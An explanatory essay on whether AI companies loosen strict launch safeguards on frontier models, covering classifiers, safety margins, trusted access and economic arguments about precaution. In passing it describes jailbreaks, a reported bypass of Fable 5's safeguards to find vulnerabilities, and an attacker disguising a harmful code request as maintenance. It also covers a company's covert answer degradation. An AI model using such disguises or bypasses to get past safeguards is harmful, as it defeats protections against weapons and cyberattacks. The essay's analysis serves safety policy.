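# Do precautionary restrictions on AI models get relaxed after launch?

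## How AI companies restrict a model at launch, and why they promise to loosen later

A launch restriction is a limit that an AI company puts on a new model at release because it does not know how much harm malicious users could do with the model. Some limits stop the model from doing certain tasks, such as helping to write a computer virus, and others restrict who may use it. In 2026 two leading developers described their own limits as too tight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June and said in the launch announcement that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told users in *Path to Astra* (2026) to expect "more friction than we ultimately intend" from its next model. Both companies said they would loosen the limits later.

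Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their models because of similar concerns. Anthropic found that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

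### The layers of restriction

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model's abilities. No single safeguard stops a determined attacker, so companies combine several, an approach known as defence in depth.

The innermost layer is the trained refusal, in which developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. Users can sometimes get around it with a jailbreak, an unusual way of phrasing or staging a request that gets the model to answer anyway. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for other layers to catch.

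Usually that layer is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers during the conversation and flags those in a prohibited category. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it starts with written rules about what to allow and what to block, turns them into training examples, and trains the classifier on those. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and retrain it without changing the main model, which makes it equally practical to loosen or tighten a restriction after launch.

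Companies respond to flags differently. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI pauses the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withholds the answer if it breaks the rules, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Anthropic mostly uses a fallback, handing the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 came out, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice whenever the switch happened.

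Anthropic had planned one exception to that notice. It meant to degrade Fable 5's answers without telling the user when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Researchers protested, and by the following evening the company had replaced the hidden limit with an open fallback, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Disclosure affects whether restrictions are relaxed after launch, because users can hardly press a company to relax a restriction they do not know about.

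Classifiers mostly judge one exchange at a time, while account monitoring covers a longer period. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic described summarizing individual interactions and searching the summaries for patterns, such as a large influence campaign, in which each interaction looks harmless on its own. It can then warn the account holder or close the account. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so two people asking the same question can face different restrictions.

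Trusted access, by contrast, gives vetted people or organisations looser safeguards than everyone else. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic described exempting some users from its classifiers after checking by hand that they complied with its policies, kept their own information secure and belonged to a legitimate organisation. By November 2026, Anthropic had extended this arrangement by offering one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

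The tightest restriction is limited release, in which only users the company picks get access to the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to partners in a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing, citing the large jump in the model's capabilities. About 200 organisations had access before Fable 5 brought the same class of model to the public, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*. A company can also restrict a single ability. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

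### Two kinds of mistake

The day after Fable 5 came out, the writer at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" The classifier flagged the question and the weaker model answered. This was a false positive, a harmless request that the safeguard blocks. Anthropic had fixed this one by the time the article appeared. The opposite mistake is a false negative, a harmful request that the safeguard lets through. For example, an attacker might paste in the code of a system he intends to break into, say he maintains it, and ask for a list of its weak points. If the classifier mistakes the request for routine maintenance, he gets the list.

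Better engineering could presumably prevent most blunders like the protein question. The attacker's request is harder to handle because scanning code for weaknesses is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses that are hard to tell apart from the request alone. A defender who wants to repair the code would type the same words. Professional work in biology raises the same difficulty, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

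Anthropic has published how it tries to decide which cybersecurity requests to block. It aims to block outright any request that would help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks much of the daily work of security professionals, including penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), until it can better restrict that work to people it trusts. It intends to allow debugging and secure coding. It would also like to allow low-risk requests that fall between these groups, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but it still blocks a large fraction of them.

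Most of that in-between blocking is deliberate. Anthropic has its classifier block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company can widen or narrow this margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A careful company might block requests very broadly because letting a harmful one through can do far more damage than blocking a harmless one. Let *p* be the chance that a given request is harmful, *H* the harm done if a harmful request gets through, and *B* the harm done by blocking a harmless one. Blocking makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or when *p* exceeds *B* / (*B* + *H*). If a company thinks missing a harmful request is a million times worse than blocking a harmless one (an invented ratio, but not an absurd one for biological weapons), it should block anything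 with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Harmful requests are rare, so nearly everything it blocks will be harmless. A high rate of false positives therefore doesn't prove that the company has made a mistake.

The same inequality shows what would justify loosening. The classifier may get better at telling requests apart, so that *p* for the protein question drops to nearly zero. Or *H* may shrink because the model no longer gives an attacker anything he could not get elsewhere.

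### Why release a model with safeguards that are too strict

Anthropic restricted Fable 5 at launch mainly so that it could release the model sooner. It blocked almost all biology questions, and said that waiting for a finer classifier would have delayed general release by "weeks or months". In the meantime, people such as programmers and accountants could use the model more or less unhindered. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback at all, but that average doesn't show how unevenly the restrictions affected users. Biologists were in effect still using the old model for most professional purposes.

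Strict guardrails also make a company more confident about releasing a model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt surer of its guardrails, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). This is consistent with the admission that the guardrails were too broad, since a company can be fairly sure of catching the dangerous questions about viruses if it catches nearly all questions about viruses.

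Companies also learn from real use after launch. Their testers cannot think of everything that millions of people will ask, and real use quickly turns up false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. OpenAI presented the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol partly as a test of whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, and said it would use their feedback to cut unnecessary blocks. Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch new attacks and partly to find and reduce false positives. But companies find out about false positives faster than about harmful requests that get through, because a chemist whose question is blocked will complain, often in public, while someone who gets a harmful request past the classifier has reason to keep quiet.

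These explanations from the companies leave out money. Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Anthropic's Opus models, Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, so delaying the launch by weeks would presumably have lost the company revenue. The stated reasons may still be true, but a strict early launch benefits the company even if it never loosens the restrictions, and the promise to loosen them makes such a launch easier for customers to accept.

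The promises were loosely worded. Anthropic hoped to narrow its classifiers "as soon as possible" and OpenAI planned to "keep calibrating" Astra's safeguards, but neither announcement gave a date or a target false-positive rate. Penn told Axios that she expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks over time, but had no clear timeline for a wider trusted-access programme.

### Restrictions that a government imposes

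Companies chose the restrictions described so far and can lift them, but a government can also impose restrictions. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The decision was not Anthropic's, so no promise it made could have restored access before the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

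The line between restrictions a company chooses and those a government imposes can be blurry. OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and said in the same announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The restriction was formally OpenAI's choice, but dropping it without the government's agreement would have been awkward.

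A company restriction can also outlast the government pressure that prompted it. The export controls followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure Poireault (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and reported that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. The export controls ended after 18 days, but Anthropic kept the extra blocking as its own safeguard, to refine when it saw fit.

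### A question with two sides

A company can keep a restriction after the reason for it has gone, or lift it too soon, so whether companies loosen restrictions as promised is not the only question to ask.

The first can happen without any change in the model. Anthropic illustrates this, in a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. In the terms used above, *H* has fallen sharply. A company that kept blocking such requests only because it always had would inconvenience defenders without any benefit.

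There is a real case of the second, although the safeguard lapsed without anyone deciding to relax it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months on traffic from contractors, about 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Help with biological weapons had not become any less dangerous during those months.

Simply counting the restrictions lifted would treat the lapse as progress and penalize a company for keeping a block that was still needed. Avoiding both errors requires comparing each change, and each failure to change, with what the company knew about the danger at the time.

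## What counts as relaxing a restriction

Any later change that lets more requests or users through counts as relaxing a launch restriction. These changes affect safety in very different ways, but people tend to use one word for all of them. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that the company was "loosening" its guardrails, while Anthropic presented the update as an improvement to them. In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said it had "improved our safeguards", meaning that users were less likely to trigger them. Taken literally, that definition would count switching the classifier off as the greatest improvement, because users could then never trigger it.

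At least five different changes go by the name of loosening:

1. A more accurate classifier. The company prohibits the same things as before but gets better at recognising them.
2. A lower safety margin. The company stops blocking some probably harmless requests and accepts that it will miss more harmful ones.
3. A narrower prohibited category. The company decides to allow a task that it used to block on purpose.
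4. Trusted access. Vetted users get looser safeguards while the public rule stands.
5. Replacement. The company releases a new model with different rules, and users leave the old restriction behind when they switch.

All five can reduce the number of blocked requests. A more accurate classifier can do so without letting anything dangerous through, whereas lowering the safety margin means accepting more risk, and telling the two apart requires some arithmetic.

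### Two error rates

Two rates describe how well a classifier works:

false positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

share of harmful requests caught = harmful requests blocked ÷ all harmful requests

Recall is the share of harmful requests a classifier catches, and 1 minus recall is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a classifier can get perfect recall by blocking everything or avoid false positives by blocking nothing. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), which proposes safeguards for language models used in biology, gives both rates for its filter. At one setting, the filter caught 60% of harmful requests and blocked 6.7% of harmless ones. Another setting resisted jailbreaks better but produced more false positives.

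A classifier usually scores each request by how likely it is to belong to the prohibited category, and blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones. Better training pulls the scores of the two groups further apart, so the company can block fewer harmless requests without catching fewer harmful ones. It could also block as many harmless requests as before and catch more harmful ones, or make a smaller improvement in both.

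A safeguard may have more than one threshold to set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model that followed Fable 5 in September, describes a cybersecurity safeguard with two stages. First, a probe on the main model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then assesses that traffic, and the safeguard blocks or allows it based on the combined outputs of the probe and the second model.

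### The safety margin

Anthropic explains its safety margin with diagrams that arrange requests along a strip, from clearly benign on the left, through ambiguous dual-use requests, to clearly harmful on the right. The classifier allows everything left of a boundary and blocks everything right of it. A company that trusted its classifier completely could put the boundary where the ambiguous requests begin. Anthropic puts it further left, among requests that are probably benign, and the safety margin is the band between those two points. Fable 5 had a wider margin, so its boundary was even further left.

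The margin also reduces the harm from jailbreaks. In Anthropic's diagrams, a minor jailbreak gets past the boundary but reaches only requests inside the margin, so the attacker gets an answer that was probably harmless anyway. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then was minor. Shrinking the margin therefore creates a risk that a simple test of the classifier could miss. The classifier might catch as many plainly worded harmful requests as before, while a jailbreak that used to reach only harmless material now reaches something worse.

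The diagrams make a large simplification by placing each request according to how harmful it really is, which a classifier cannot observe. An attacker who poses as the maintainer of the code he means to break into makes his request look less harmful, and so further left on the diagram, than it really is. A margin would be much less useful if no one disguised requests. The diagrams don't show how many disguised requests a given margin catches, which has to be measured.

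The diagram that Anthropic published with its August biology update shows the boundary moving to the right. Anthropic attributed the move to a classifier that had become better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. That may well be true, but the diagram could look the same if Anthropic had simply accepted more risk.

### The same fall in blocks, with different results

The number of queries a classifier blocks is little guide to its safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose users send 1,000,000 biology queries, of which 100 are harmful. Classifier A, in use at launch, blocks 20% of the harmless queries and 99% of the harmful ones. The company then replaces it with Classifier B, which blocks 3% of the harmless queries. A careful version of B would still block 99% of the harmful queries, while a lax version would block 80%.

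| | Classifier A | Classifier B, careful | Classifier B, lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless queries blocked | 199,980 | 29,997 | 29,997 |
| Harmful queries blocked | 99 | 99 | 80 |
| Total blocks | 200,079 | 30,096 | 30,077 |
| Fall in total blocks | – | 84.96% | 84.97% |
| Harmful queries missed | 1 | 1 | 20 |

With either version, the company can truthfully announce that it has cut blocks by about 85%. The lax version misses twenty times as many harmful queries, and it cuts blocks slightly more because each miss is one fewer block. Harmful queries are so rare here that even a version that caught none of them would reduce blocks by only a little more, 85.01%.

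Whether the lax version is still better than Classifier A depends on the stakes. It unblocks 169,983 harmless queries and lets through 19 more harmful ones, or roughly 8,900 harmless queries for each extra miss. It is therefore better if missing a harmful query is less than 8,900 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is probably true for a spam classifier. For biological weapons, the lax version would be much worse if a miss is a million times as bad, as supposed earlier.

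Since nearly all blocked queries are harmless, a large published fall in blocks on the same set of queries means that the false positive rate has dropped, and users will notice the difference. The queries have to be the same because blocks can also fall when fewer queries come in. If Classifier A stayed in place and frustrated biologists took most of their questions elsewhere, reducing queries from a million to 150,000, blocks would also fall by 85%.

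The drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful queries now get through. To show that, a company has to publish the classifier's recall (the share of harmful queries it catches) before and after the change, measured on the same harmful examples, which it must first collect or write. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing and said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no recall figure. "Generally" could mean 99% or, at a stretch, 80%. Anthropic did report recall on a set of harmful examples for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, which scored at the top of the scale.

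### Changing the rule, the users or the model

A company can also relax a restriction by allowing something it used to prohibit, without changing its classifier's accuracy or margin. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. However, anyone, including an attacker, can download the source of open-source software. The closest Anthropic comes to answering this objection is to argue that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers overall. It also still blocks users from turning a flaw into a working attack.

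Anthropic reported this change as a reduction in errors. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributed the drop partly to users now being allowed to look for vulnerabilities. When a company narrows a blocked category, requests it used to block on purpose become false positives in retrospect, so its false positive rate can fall even if its classifiers are no better at telling requests apart. The announcement later described the 60% as a fall in "interventions per session", which is more accurate.

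One of Anthropic's restricted categories can narrow without anyone rewriting it. Anthropic's list of high-risk tasks that Fable 5's classifiers block includes finding vulnerabilities "not easily found by other widely available models". As other models improve, fewer vulnerabilities fit that description. But the classifier will not adjust by itself, so until Anthropic retrains it, it may keep blocking tasks that the written rule no longer covers.

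Trusted access relaxes a restriction for certain users rather than for certain requests. A question about growing a virus is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a vaccine laboratory that the company has checked, so the company can safely answer it there and refuse it elsewhere. OpenAI runs such a programme for life science institutions. It considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do, and gives approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The exemption can also be limited by subject. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers while keeping the cybersecurity ones.

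A trusted-access programme relaxes a restriction only for the people it admits, so its effect depends on how many get in. Admitting a few dozen institutions would leave most biologists under the original restriction, while accepting almost every applicant would come close to lifting the public rule. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists who can apply for the less restricted model but not how many applicants the company has accepted.

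Replacing a model with a newer one is the hardest change to assess because the danger changes along with the rules. A newer model is usually more capable, so a harmful request that gets past the same safeguards may do more damage. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.1 both tightened and loosened the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the potential for greater damage, but it also allowed vulnerability discovery and expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

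Whether a restriction counts as relaxed also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model already on sale. In biology, Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, then extended the block to most of biology and chemistry with Fable 5. A later model's rules will look much looser than Fable 5's at launch, but may still look strict compared with those of the models before Fable 5.

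A company can also make a restriction less inconvenient without relaxing it. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. Users got better answers, but the change did not allow more of their requests to reach Fable.

### Hard cases

Anthropic replaced its hidden limit on frontier AI development with a visible fallback, a change that is hard to classify under this definition. Many users welcomed it, but Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement that gives the reason: users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, whereas Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly. Anthropic had expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic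 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The change made Anthropic more honest about the limit, but it was not a relaxation, because it let no additional requests through and may have blocked more. Willison was glad that the limit was no longer hidden but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category, which would have been a relaxation.

People also disagree about whether this limit was a precaution. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's stated worry about speeding up other developers, who might lack comparable safeguards. According to Goldman, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, told his followers that the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. A limit that protects a company from competitors is not a launch restriction in the sense used here, even if it looks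 the same to users. Anthropic may have had both safety and competitive motives.

The reason for a limit also matters when a company lifts it only for paying users. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for two weeks and then charge subscribers extra until it had enough computing capacity. The charge would limit who could use the model, but the reason for it was a lack of capacity, so ending it would not show how the company handles danger.

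Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is different, because the company introduced it for safety. Some businesses cannot accept such storage, so the rule amounted to a ban for them. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that would keep the data on the customer's own cloud servers and monitor it there. Until that system was ready, eligible enterprise customers could use the model without any storage. Anthropic therefore relaxed the old safeguard for them before the new one was working, and some customers were still using the model without storage in November.

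Lifting a restriction only for certain customers may be trusted access or an exemption for valuable customers, depending on what makes them eligible. A company knows more about a bank with a contract than about an anonymous account, but the size of a contract is poor evidence of good intentions. OpenAI's life science programme requires an institution to have a service agreement and to satisfy OpenAI about its security. Such an arrangement is trusted access if the company would turn away a customer who could pay but failed the checks.

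Finally, a company can keep a rule on paper without enforcing it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 notes that the company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The new safeguard tightened the restriction by starting to enforce that prohibition. The reverse happened when Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers lapsed on contractors' traffic while the policy stayed the same. More harmful requests could get through, so this was a relaxation in effect, but it does not help to show that Anthropic keeps its promises, because nobody had weighed any evidence first. Someone who followed only the company's published rules would not have noticed either change.

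## Why a promise to loosen may not be kept, or may be kept for the wrong reasons

The argument for starting strict assumes that a looser model might do irreversible harm, that the company will know more about the danger in a few months, and that it can lift the restriction then if the danger turns out to be small. If all three assumptions hold, a strict launch inconveniences users somewhat but lets the company choose later, when it knows more.

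### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about natural areas that development would destroy. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a simpler version. A planner can develop a tract of wild land in either of two periods, and development is permanent. The planner knows what development would earn in the first period but not what wild or developed land will be worth in the second, and may find out in between. That knowledge helps only if the land is still wild, because the planner can then choose the better use.

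Let *W* be the later value of wild land and *D* the later value of developed land. A planner who expects to learn nothing can only pick whichever is higher on average, which is worth max(E[*W*], E[*D*]), where E is the average over all possibilities. If the planner instead keeps the land wild and then learns which is higher, they can choose the higher value in every case, which is worth E[max(*W*, *D*)]. This is never less than the first amount, and the difference is the option value of leaving the land alone.

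Option value can matter even when development looks far better than preservation. Fisher and Hanemann give a partly invented example about a wild relative of maize from the mountains of Mexico. Developing its habitat has expected future benefits of about $3.1 billion, compared with $0.76 billion for preserving it. The option value is still $328 million, so the planner should develop now only if doing so earns at least $328 million more than preservation in the current period.

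Loosening an AI model's restrictions is easier to reverse than clearing a forest, because the company can tighten the classifier again the next day. But it cannot take back an answer it has already given to someone building a weapon, so the argument applies to harms of that kind and hardly at all to the inconvenience of a blocked question about protein.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the company can lift the restriction. Suppose unrestricted use is worth 10 to users in each of two periods. There is a 25% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case allowing unrestricted use causes a one-time, irreversible harm of 60. The company finds out after the first period whether the model is dangerous.

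| What the company does | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the model at launch | 20 | −40 | 5 |
| Starts strict, loosens only if safe | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Starts strict, never loosens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts strict, loosens whatever it has learned | 10 | −50 | −5 |

Starting strict is the best policy if the company acts on what it learns. If it never loosens, users would have been better off on average with an open launch. The strict start is worthwhile only if the chance that the company loosens after good news is above two in three (two thirds of 7.5 is 5). Loosening regardless of the evidence is the worst policy, because it carries the same risk as an open launch for half the benefit.

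The alternative to a strict launch is sometimes a later launch rather than an open one. Anthropic says that without the restrictions, Fable 5 would have been released later for everyone. Compared with that delay, programmers gained from the strict launch even if biologists never got their access back.

### Whether the company will learn, and whether it can undo the restriction

The argument also fails if the company learns nothing by waiting. The OECD lists the opportunity to gather new information as a condition for this kind of option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns equally fast whether or not anyone develops the land. That is reasonable for research on wild plants but less so for AI, because a company learns partly from what users do with a model. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning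 by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which risks spreading a dangerous technology before anyone knows it is dangerous.

A limited trial is a compromise between keeping a restriction and lifting it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding whether to adopt AI, and finds that a pilot can be worth paying for because the firm learns from it without committing. Trusted access could similarly help a developer learn before deciding whether to lift a launch restriction, although vetted scientists will reveal little about how attackers behave.

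A company's knowledge can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research. In the model, knowledge loses value as capability grows, and in one setting it loses half its value with each unit of progress. With three versions of Fable in six months, evidence that a restriction on the first was unnecessary may have come too late to show much about the third.

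The remaining premise is that the company can undo the restriction. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) examines precautions that are themselves hard to reverse. Irreversible pollution damage is a reason to act early, but a rule that forces power stations to buy expensive filters has costs that nobody can recover, which is a reason to wait. In the paper's basic model, where none of the cost can be recovered, the rule is justified only when the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the ordinary break-even level. γ is always above 1 and falls as the future becomes more uncertain. If γ drops from 3 to 2, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2. When the cost can't be recovered, greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to delay the precaution, the opposite of what it meant for the wild land.

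An AI company can technically undo most launch restrictions by retraining a classifier, but it may not want to.

### Best to announce, but not best to carry out

A company can sincerely promise at launch to loosen restrictions, then have little reason to do so later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why this happens to governments. They call a policy consistent if, at each date, it is the best choice given what has already happened. The best overall plan often fails this test because people act on what they expect the government to do later, and once they have acted, the planned policy may no longer be the best choice.

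One of their examples is a flood plain on which nobody should build. People would not build there if they believed that the government would never pay for dams. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice, so they build and the government pays. Patents are meant to encourage people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. If a government allowed copying each time for that reason, there would soon be few new inventions.

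A promise to loosen, like the promise of a patent, can lose its value to whoever made it once others have acted on it. Suppose a biology laboratory picks a restricted model over a rival's because the company says the blocks will shrink. Half a year later, the laboratory has built its software around the model and would find it expensive to leave. The company already has the customer, and keeping the promise would still take engineering time and add some risk. A promise to stay strict until the evidence is in can fail in the same way. It reassures officials and critics at launch, when they are paying attention, but the critics may have moved on by the time customers press for access. This problem, known as time inconsistency, explains why either promise might fail but doesn't predict which one will.

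Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even though their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict of interest. An apparent change of plan isn't always a sign of the problem. Kydland and Prescott allow for uncertainty by letting plans depend on what people observe, so a company that promised to loosen a restriction if its tests went well, and kept it because they went badly, would be following its plan.

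A planner sometimes has no reason to abandon a plan that depends on evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who limits how fast a firm may scale up a risky technology and adjusts the limit as information arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it discounts harm to others. They also prove that, among policies with that guarantee, only this one is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. But their regulator wants what is best for society. An AI company that sets and lifts its own restrictions is both the regulator and the firm, so the proof doesn't show that it will keep to such a limit.

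### Who gets the blame

The main obstacle to loosening restrictions is that people blame decision-makers for visible disasters but seldom for benefits that never arrive. Economists have argued about this for decades in the case of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines Americans can buy. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

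The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect in a 1973 study, whose estimates the political scientist David Seidman summarised in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). Peltzman estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million a year because fewer new drugs and less information reached them, and about $50 million more through weaker competition. The FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important ones had stayed stable. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and he objected that the agency's judgement of which drugs were important was subjective. His totals depend on a long chain of assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how large the loss was.

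Evidence from the FDA suggests more directly that blame makes regulators cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said Congress had held too many hearings criticising approvals to count, but the agency could not find one about its failure to approve a drug. Schmidt had an interest in complaining about Congress, but GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) reports that other officials also told government auditors that the hearings of the late 1960s and early 1970s had made the agency very cautious. Applications submitted in 1975 and later approved took about 20 months on average, although the law set a limit of six months unless the agency and the applicant agreed to an extension.

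Henry Miller, a former FDA official who became a critic of the agency, says that in the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, which quotes the story, adds that the mistake of approving a bad drug tends to get corrected because patients fall ill and complain, whereas patients who would have benefited from an unapproved drug may never know that it exists.

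Regulators may also be cautious because waiting lets them learn more. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a regulator that guards its reputation for protecting patients and cannot easily reverse an approval. It approves a drug only when the benefit exceeds both the risk to its reputation and the value of learning more. The value of learning more is Arrow and Fisher's option value again, and it would justify some delay even if nobody blamed the regulator for mistakes. A long delay is therefore not enough to show that fear of blame caused it.

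The benefits lost to a restriction can also become visible. When Peltzman testified before the Senate, the chairman, Gaylord Nelson, demanded that he name one significant drug that Americans were missing, and treated his refusal as proof that he had no case. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, later compared particular drugs available in Britain and the United States. FDA officials took his work seriously, and by 1974 he was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly. A former FDA official, drawing on a book by Daniel Carpenter, recounts in Asterisk that patients with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access to experimental drugs in the 1980s, and that their attacks on the agency's moral standing changed its behaviour more than complaints about delay had. Carpenter has called the idea that regulation only ever tightens "pretty easily falsified", in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel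 Carpenter on Smart Regulation* (2021).

The losses of blocked AI users are more like the individual drugs Wardell named than the totals Peltzman estimated, because each user can identify what was lost. A biologist who sees a fallback notice knows what she has lost and can post about it online within a minute. As long as AI companies disclose their restrictions, the gap between the blame for allowing harm and the blame for blocking useful work is therefore probably smaller for them than it was for the FDA. The gap remains for biological weapons, because one attack would bring more blame than any number of complaints from biologists.

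### Customers, rivals and revenue

Fear of blame can also make a decision-maker lenient, if the people who complain are those under restriction. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes economist Clare Leaver's study of the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. In states that shortened commissioners' terms, the share of utilities facing a formal review of their rates fell from about 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. Commissioners with less secure jobs may have avoided reviews because utilities would protest. They may also have been new and still learning the work, and the study doesn't settle which explanation is right.

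An AI company has a stronger reason to listen to complaints because the people complaining pay it. A customer whose request is blocked may switch to a competitor, and large customers can bargain over the terms of use. This pressure may explain why Anthropic waived its storage rule for some enterprise customers before the replacement was ready. The company also does not bear all the harm its model might cause. Most victims of a cyberattack would not be its customers, and no company can pay out more than it owns. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume in their model that a firm is less affected by harm than society is, or captures an outsized share of the gains.

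Rivals give a company more reason to loosen its restrictions, in two ways that are easy to confuse. If a rival already gives the same help to anyone who asks, blocking it prevents less harm, which is a good reason to loosen. Some companies' safety frameworks explicitly allow for this. But a rival may also be winning customers with looser rules, which gives the company a commercial reason to loosen even if doing so makes an attack more likely.

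### A small model of the decision

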